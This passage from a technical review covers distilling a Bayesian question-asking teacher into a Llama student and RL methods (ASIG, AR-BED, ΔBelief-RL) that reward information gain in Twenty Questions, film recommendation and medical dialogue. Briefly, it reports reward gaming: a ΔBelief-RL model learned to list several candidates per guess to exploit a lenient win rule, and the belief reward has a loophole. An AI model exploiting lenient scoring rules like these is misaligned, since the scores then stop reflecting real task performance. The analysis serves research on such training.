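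In the film task, a simulated user has hidden weights between 0 and 0.9 on eight attributes, such as pace, realism and emotional intensity. The utility of a film is the weighted sum of its scores. The model sees the scores of 20 films the user has watched and 40 they have not. It asks ten questions, each comparing two of the watched films, which form 190 pairs. The user answers "yes", "no" or, if the two films tie exactly, "no preference". The model then recommends one of the 40 unseen films. Its score is the film's normalised rank,

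$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{39}$$

which is 0 for the user's favourite, 1 for their least favourite and 0.5 on average for a random pick.

The teacher is a small Bayesian program with no neural network. It gives each attribute an independent Gaussian variable $z_k$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start, and converts it into a weight between 0 and 0.9:

$$w_k = \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

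The response model is Bradley–Terry with a temperature of 0.1, so a film whose utility is only 0.3 higher than the other's is chosen 95% of the time. The simulated users never make mistakes, but the model allows for them because the update uses the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is undefined at zero.

The exact posterior is not Gaussian, so the teacher uses a variational update. After answer $y_t$, it searches for the new belief $q$ that maximises

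$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(y_t \mid w)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

The first term is higher for beliefs under which the answer was likely. The second penalizes moving away from the previous belief $q_{t-1}$. The result would be exactly what Bayes' rule gives if $q$ could take any shape, but with $q$ restricted to independent Gaussians, it is the closest approximation of that form. Guo and Sanner's moment matching has the same purpose but measures closeness in the opposite direction.

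To choose a question, the teacher draws 64 sets of weights from its belief, estimates the expected information gain (EIG) of each of the 190 pairs, and asks about the pair with the highest EIG. After the tenth answer, it recommends the unseen film with the highest utility under its average weights.

### One turn of the written belief

Li and colleagues ran the teacher on 3,600 artificial conversations, none of which shared a user or a set of films with the benchmark. They then fine-tuned a student model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to reproduce the conversations in two formats. The first contained only the questions and the final recommendation. In the second, the student also had to write the teacher's average weights before each question. The table shows these written weights before and after the first answer in one conversation.

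| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After the answer "no" | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The question was whether the user would prefer the first film to the second, so "no" means they prefer the second. Judging by the changes, the second film had more of attribute 7 and less of attribute 8, and the two were similar in most other respects.

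The answer affects the recommendation by changing the films' utilities. Suppose two unseen films differ only in these two attributes, with one scoring 0.8 on attribute 7 and 0.2 on attribute 8, and the other the reverse. Before the answer, the two attributes contribute 0.45 to each film's utility. Afterwards, they contribute 0.54 to the first film's and 0.37 to the second's. Before recommending a film, the student writes out the utility of all 40 films in this way and names the one with the highest.

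The written belief contains only averages and omits the teacher's uncertainty about each weight, which also affects the choice of question.

### Results for 1,000 simulated users

Training lowered the normalised rank of the student's recommended film from 0.496 to 0.100, or from about 20th place out of 40 to 5th. The teacher scored 0.071, or about 4th place. The student found the user's favourite film for 34.5% of users, compared with 3.2% before training and 41.0% for the teacher.

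Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in Badola and colleagues' results, scored 0.16. The comparison favours the student because it had trained on the task thousands of times, while Gemini had only a prompt. Gemini's score also dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

The other tasks are working out three hidden logic circuits from 18 queries and guessing a secret word from a list of 40. The student solved 93% of the circuit puzzles, up from none before training, and needed 3.4 attempts per word instead of 32.

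Li and colleagues chose some of the film teacher's settings by looking at its results on the benchmark's test users. This does not seem to have inflated the student's score much, because the student found the favourite for 32% of users in 200 new conversations. The simulated users are a larger limitation because they fit the teacher's assumptions almost perfectly. Their utility is a weighted sum of the listed attributes, and they answer every comparison correctly. Qiu and colleagues' participants often departed from their stated preferences, so the same student would probably do worse with people.

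### Why copying the questions was not enough

The student that learned only the questions and the final recommendation scored 0.396, not much better than a random pick. Li and colleagues found out why by testing its questions and its recommendations separately. They gave the student its teacher's questions and answers and had it make only the recommendation. They also calculated the best recommendation possible from the student's own questions. The table gives the share of users whose favourite film was recommended in each case.

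| Questions asked by | Student recommends | Best possible recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 8.5% | 30.5% |
| Teacher | 8.5% | 47.3% |

Better questions made no difference because the student could not use the answers. To recommend a film, it had to infer eight weights from ten comparisons, then apply them to 40 films with 320 multiplications, before it wrote the first word of the title. Writing down the weights and utilities breaks this into small steps. The student trained to write them down recommended the film it had given the highest utility in 98% of conversations, so most of its remaining errors came from the questions and the inferred weights.

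Other experiments also show that learning about a person and acting on that knowledge are separate skills. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to state the user's preferences but not to recommend flights, its stated preferences implied the right flight 79% of the time, but its recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Badola and colleagues had one model ask the questions about films and another make the recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.16 when it did both, and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 0.33 (lower is better). Pairing the two models gave about 0.25 whichever one asked the questions, so the questions and the final choice contributed about equally to the stronger model's lead.

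Models that reason at length before answering may overcome the difficulty with the final choice without special training. In *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence, but only modestly better at choosing which evidence to collect. Such models might therefore learn more from a Bayesian teacher's questions than from its final choices.

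### What makes a good teacher

Li and colleagues also trained students on teachers that chose questions or calculated beliefs differently. The table gives the normalised rank in the film task, where lower is better.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student without written beliefs | Student with written beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian belief, highest EIG | 0.071 | 0.396 | 0.100 |
| Gaussian belief, random questions | 0.090 | 0.390 | 0.208 |
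| Gaussian belief, least predictable answer | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.208 |
| Near-exact belief, highest EIG | 0.035 | 0.398 | 0.069 |

The teacher did only a little worse when it chose questions at random. It still did slightly better than the EIG teacher's student, so on this task good inference matters more than good questions. The choice of questions made a much larger difference to the students. The random teacher's student repeated 80% of its questions and asked about only two different pairs in a typical conversation.

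This is probably because nothing in a conversation predicts a random teacher's next question. Li and colleagues had the student always write its most probable continuation, so if all pairs look about equally probable, a slight bias towards one can make the student repeat it. An EIG teacher's questions depend on the earlier answers, which gives the student a pattern to learn. EIG's advantage in this experiment may therefore come partly from being easier to imitate. The circuit task is stronger evidence that informative questions help in themselves, because its teachers never repeat a query. On that task, the EIG teacher's student solved 93% of puzzles and the random teacher's student solved 59%.

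Even the EIG teacher's student repeated 30% of its questions about films. The teacher repeated 6%, because its response model counts the answer to a repeated question as new evidence, although the simulated user always gives the same answer. A rule against repeating pairs would fix this. Li and colleagues also found that the student's questions were on average 0.23 bits less informative than the best one available, compared with 0.08 bits for the teacher's questions and 0.29 for random ones. Through imitation, the student therefore learned to interpret answers much better than it learned to choose questions.

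The near-exact teacher replaces the Gaussians with 200,000 possible sets of weights. This keeps the links between attributes that independent Gaussians lose, and it produced the best student on the film task, with a normalised rank of 0.069. On the circuit task, more exact inference made the student worse. Both the exact and the approximate teacher solved every puzzle, but the exact teacher's student solved 84% and the approximate teacher's student 93%. Without written beliefs, these rates were 64% and 92%. In most of the failures, the student's queries had already determined the answer, but the student wrote it down incorrectly.

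Li and colleagues suggest that the exact teacher may be harder to predict because several queries are often equally informative, and it picks among them at random. The approximate teacher's small errors may break such ties more consistently. They have not tested this explanation, and chance could explain some of the difference because they trained each student only once. In the word task, two students without written beliefs had identical training data, yet one failed to find the word in 39% of games and the other in 25%.

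A larger language model was a worse teacher than the Bayesian program. As the teacher, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.409 on the training conversations, and its student scored 0.433 on the benchmark.

### Transfer to new tasks

There is little reason to use the student for the film task itself. The teacher gives better recommendations and takes 3.3 seconds for a whole conversation on an ordinary processor, while the student takes about two minutes on a graphics processor. A student would be worth training if it could work on tasks for which nobody can write a Bayesian teacher, as Qiu and colleagues' models did in web shopping.

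Li and colleagues tested for this by training students on two of their tasks and trying them on the third. The students learned both training tasks but did not transfer the skill to the third. After training on circuits and words, the student found the favourite film for 2.8% of users, compared with 2.2% for the untrained model. On words, the number of attempts hardly changed. On circuits, training on the other tasks made the student worse. Its queries contained enough information to identify the circuits in only 5% of puzzles, compared with 46% for the untrained model. All three tasks used a common answer format, so formatting errors do not explain the failure.

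Li and colleagues also tested whether students could at least recognise an informative question. They trained the students to rank eight candidate questions by EIG on two tasks, then had them rank candidates from the third. The students did no better than the untrained model, whichever task was held out. With films held out, the test could hardly have shown a benefit, because even a student trained on films ranked the candidates little better than chance.

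These results are compatible with Qiu and colleagues' successful transfer, because Li and colleagues' students had to transfer between more varied tasks. Both studies used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so model size does not explain the different results. Qiu and colleagues' students always used a user's earlier choices to pick an option from a new list. The hotel task changed little except the attributes, and even the shopping task kept the same pattern of recommendation and feedback. Li and colleagues' students had to move between weights, logic circuits and spelling, each with its own kind of question, answer and written belief. A student trained on circuits and words was given no examples of a person's preferences or of how to turn comparisons into a recommendation.

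Qiu and colleagues' students also never had to choose what to ask, the skill that Li and colleagues' film student learned least well even on its own task. The most useful test for preference elicitation would combine the two studies by training a student to choose comparisons between films, then having it interview people about hotels or flats.

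## Training language models with information gain as the reward

The student model for films that Li and colleagues trained by imitation learned to interpret answers better than it learned to choose questions. Its training data included the teacher's question at each point in a conversation, but not how much worse another question would have been. Reinforcement learning adds this comparison. The model writes its own questions during training, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to ask questions like those that scored well. If the score is expected information gain (EIG), this is another form of amortisation, and the trained model asks questions without BED-LLM's search through candidates at every turn.

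### Scoring questions against one another

Three recent systems, ASIG, AR-BED and ΔBelief-RL, use a training rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, such as eight possible next questions at one point in a conversation. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the rule compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

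Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. Suppose a letting agency's model writes four questions with EIGs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 bits. The average is 0.5 bits, so their values of $A_i$ are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. After training, the model will ask questions like the first two more often in similar conversations.

Rewarding only success would give a weak model little to learn from. If it wins 8% of its games of Twenty Questions, more than half of all groups of eight games contain no win. Every game in such a group has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Even a win doesn't show which questions helped.

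### ASIG: the model's own beliefs

ASIG (Amortised Sequential Information Gathering), by Hartmann and colleagues, calculates EIG from the beliefs of the model it is training. As in BED-LLM, the model suggests about 15 hypotheses and predicts the answer under each one. ASIG adds a reward for success, which is 5 points for naming the target and −1 for any other question. The total reward is

$$R = \text{EIG} + \frac{r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3}{2.71}$$

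where $r_1$ is the success reward for the question itself, and $r_2$ and $r_3$ are those for the next two questions. The second term is −1 if none of the three names the target and 1.85 if the first one does. This difference is almost three times the largest EIG a yes/no question can have, so success dominates when a correct guess is within reach. Early in the game, all eight attempts usually fail, the second term is the same for each, and only EIG separates them.

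Rewarding EIG alone would discourage guessing. With 15 equally likely hypotheses, guessing one of them has an EIG of only 0.35 bits. The untrained model already made few specific guesses, so Hartmann and colleagues left EIG out of the reward for the first half of training.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 targets from 20 categories, such as cities and furniture, and tested them on animals and plants. The table adds ASIG's success rates to the earlier ones for the untrained models and BED-LLM.

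| Model | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate. The trained model runs as fast as the untrained one and over 25 times faster than BED-LLM. The larger model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. BED-LLM still did better on plants at both model sizes.

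In one game, the target was a honey bee. The untrained model established that the animal was a herbivore living in groups, then used most of its remaining questions to ask about deer, pigs, horses, camels and other mammals. It never asked whether the animal was a mammal. The trained model asked that first and found the bee in 11 questions.

Some of the smaller model's improvement may come from guessing sooner, because it named specific targets earlier in the game after training. The larger model guessed about as often as before. Hartmann and colleagues have not yet measured how much EIG and the success reward each contribute. A later experiment by Kriz and colleagues suggests that the success reward matters. They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a different small model, with ASIG's EIG reward alone, and it did no better than the untrained model unless they let it reason before each question.

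### AR-BED: an external model of the answers

EIG computed from a model's own beliefs can be a poor measure of how good its questions are. If the model is confidently wrong about which animals lay eggs, a question about eggs can receive a high EIG even though the model will misread the answer. Another problem, which Kriz and colleagues point out, is that each training step changes the model's beliefs as well as its questions, so the standard for judging questions keeps changing.

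Their system, AR-BED (Amortized Reasoning for Bayesian Experimental Design), uses a fixed standard instead. It starts with a list of 200 equally likely animals. For every question, GPT-5 estimates the probability of the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal. AR-BED uses these estimates as its response model to update the belief after each answer. Because the list is finite, it can calculate the EIG of the next question exactly under these probabilities. It can also store and reuse the estimates. The trained model doesn't need GPT-5 or the list to choose its questions.

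AR-BED also trains the reasoning that the model writes before each question. The reward applies to the reasoning and the question together, so the model learns to reason in ways that lead to informative questions. Without training, reasoning lowered Gemma-4-E4B's success rate in all four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. After AR-BED training, the model succeeded more often in every category than the untrained model did with or without reasoning. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

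AR-BED did better than BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories. A game took 39 seconds with AR-BED and 40 minutes with BED-LLM, and a training step took about a third as long as ASIG's. But Kriz and colleagues had removed ASIG's success reward, so they did not compare AR-BED with the full system. AR-BED also used GPT-5's knowledge during training. The test animals were not training targets, but they were on the list of 200 that defined the reward, so plants, celebrities and countries are better tests of whether the skill transfers.

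### What the reward has to cover

The list of hypotheses strongly affects what the model learns. Kriz and colleagues trained one version on a list of 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, then asked both to identify animals of any kind. The version trained on varied animals found the target in 41.3% of games, and the version trained on mammals found it in 16.7%. When every hypothesis is a mammal, the question "Is it a mammal?" has almost no EIG, so the model gets almost no reward for a question that is very useful when the target could be any animal. The version trained on mammals did worse even when the target was a mammal.

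Lengthening the varied list from 100 to 200 animals raised the success rate on plants from 28.0% to 40.7%. The success rate on animals rose only slightly, to 43.3%. Each rate comes from 150 games, so differences of less than about 11 points could be due to chance.

AR-BED's reward is an average over all the hypotheses and answers. An alternative is to reward the information that the actual answer provided. Suppose eight animals remain and the model names one. A "yes" provides 3 bits and a "no" only 0.19, for an average of 0.54, while a question that splits the animals evenly always provides 1 bit. Rewarding the actual gain would give a lucky guess three times the reward of an even split. A model trained this way found the target in 34.0% of animal games, compared with 43.3% for one trained on the average. It did better on celebrities, by 23.3% to 17.3%, but both differences are small enough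 to be due to chance.

### Rewards over several turns

A reward for the next answer alone keeps the model myopic. AR-BED can instead let the model continue for $K$ questions and add up the gains:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, \text{EIG}_{t+k}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later gains less weight. ASIG looks ahead too, but only for success, since its EIG covers a single question.

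Kriz and colleagues built a task that requires planning. A patient has one of 32 diseases, and only eight of the 24 tests for them work in any given case. A 25th test shows which eight will work but gives no information about the disease. The table gives the chance of identifying the disease for a model trained with $K = 1$ and one trained with $K = 2$.

| Tests used | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
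| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model with the longer reward learned to use the 25th test first. After one test, it does no better than random guessing, but it soon overtakes the other model. Each result comes from a single training run of a very small language model.

In Twenty Questions, looking further ahead made little difference. Over three questions, the model trained with $K = 2$ gained about 0.05 bits more in total than the one trained with $K = 1$. Preference interviews may sometimes be more like the disease task. By asking which neighbourhoods a client knows, the agency learns little about the client's taste, but it learns which comparisons the client can answer.

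### Medical dialogue

Both groups also tested their models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before someone chooses among four answers to a medical question.

| System and test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| ASIG, 7 billion parameters | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| ASIG, 14 billion parameters | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| AR-BED, skin diseases | 90.5% | 94.7% |
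| AR-BED, specialties not in training | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The two sets of results are not comparable. ASIG's models had trained only on ordinary Twenty Questions, decided when to stop asking questions, and gave the diagnosis themselves. AR-BED's model had trained on guessing games about diseases and asked exactly five questions, after which GPT-5 made the diagnosis. GPT-5's role explains much of why AR-BED's accuracy was higher even before training.

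ASIG's gains are too small to show that its skill transfers to medicine, although the smaller model gave fewer wrong answers. AR-BED's gains are larger but amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92. They also show transfer from medical guessing games to medical dialogue, which is a smaller change than from animals to medicine.

Neither group tested its system on eliciting preferences, but AR-BED's reward would be easy to adapt to pairwise comparisons. A list of possible clients, each with a set of weights, could replace the animals, and the Bradley–Terry model could replace GPT-5. The list would need to be varied, however, because if all the clients wanted low rent, the model would get almost no reward for asking about rent.

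### ΔBelief-RL: rewarding belief in the right answer

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use a simpler reward and tested it on personalisation. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, reads off the probability $b_t$ that the model gives to the right answer after each turn. The reward for a turn is

$$r_t = r_{\text{success}} + 0.1 \max\left(\log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\, 0\right) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

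where the last term penalises long games, repeated questions and invalid questions. If a question raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 4%, the belief term adds 0.14. A win is worth 2.

If the model's beliefs are consistent, then by Bayes' rule the logarithm equals the actual information gain that Kriz and colleagues compared with EIG. ΔBelief-RL needs only one probability per turn, whereas ASIG needs a list of hypotheses and a prediction for each. ΔBelief-RL also checks the model's beliefs against the known target, so a question earns the belief reward only if its answer moves the model towards the truth.

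The method ignores drops in belief because this made training more stable. This leaves a loophole, since a belief that rises from 10% to 20%, falls back and rises again earns the same reward twice. Hartmann and colleagues also object that a change in one probability may not reflect a real gain in information.

Auzina and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on Twenty Questions after both had learned the game from examples generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives their success rates on new words.

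| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without the belief reward | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

This is stronger evidence for an information reward than ASIG's results, because the middle column shows what reinforcement learning achieves without that reward. The comparison still combines two changes, since ΔBelief-RL adds the information reward and also scores each turn separately, while the standard method gives every question in a game the same score.

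The rules also inflated the success rates. Any question that mentioned the secret word counted as a win, so the model learned to list several candidates at once, such as a carrot, an onion or a potato. In a game about cities that allowed only one guess at a time, the larger ΔBelief-RL model still beat the one trained without the belief reward by 12.6 points.

For the personalisation test, Auzina and colleagues used 1,000 invented people, each with a request such as help with a budget. The model asked three questions and then gave advice. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the person and also graded the advice from 1 to 10 for how well it suited them. ΔBelief-RL scored up to 15% higher than the other methods, although its models were trained only on Twenty Questions.

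In one case, a taxidermist in Mumbai with an irregular income requested a budget. The ΔBelief-RL model asked about income and expenses, financial goals, and how much the person could save each month. The model trained without the belief reward asked whether the goal was short-term or long-term, whether it concerned retirement, and whether it concerned insurance. The last two were still yes/no questions, as in the guessing game, even though the prompt required open-ended ones.

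The result is encouraging for preference elicitation, but a language model played every user and judged the advice. Training directly on preferences would be harder, because the reward requires a known right answer. Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in a single answer may make a model's output less varied when several answers are acceptable. They leave open whether the method suits subjective tasks.

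One way around this is to reward the model for what it learns about the person. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue* (2025) proposed rewarding each turn for how much it improves the model's belief about the user's type. In *RPS* (2026), the reward depends on how much closer the model's estimate of the user's hidden information gets to the truth. Both methods require the true information about the user during training, which is easy to get for simulated users but difficult for real ones.

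*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes an approach closer to the expected value of information. A model asks questions about an incomplete request and then describes what the user wants. Its reward depends on how many hidden details the description recovers. The improvements from individual questions add up to the final score minus the score the model could have got by guessing at the start. Since the starting score is fixed, rewarding the final description approximately maximises the total value of the questions, without scoring each one separately.
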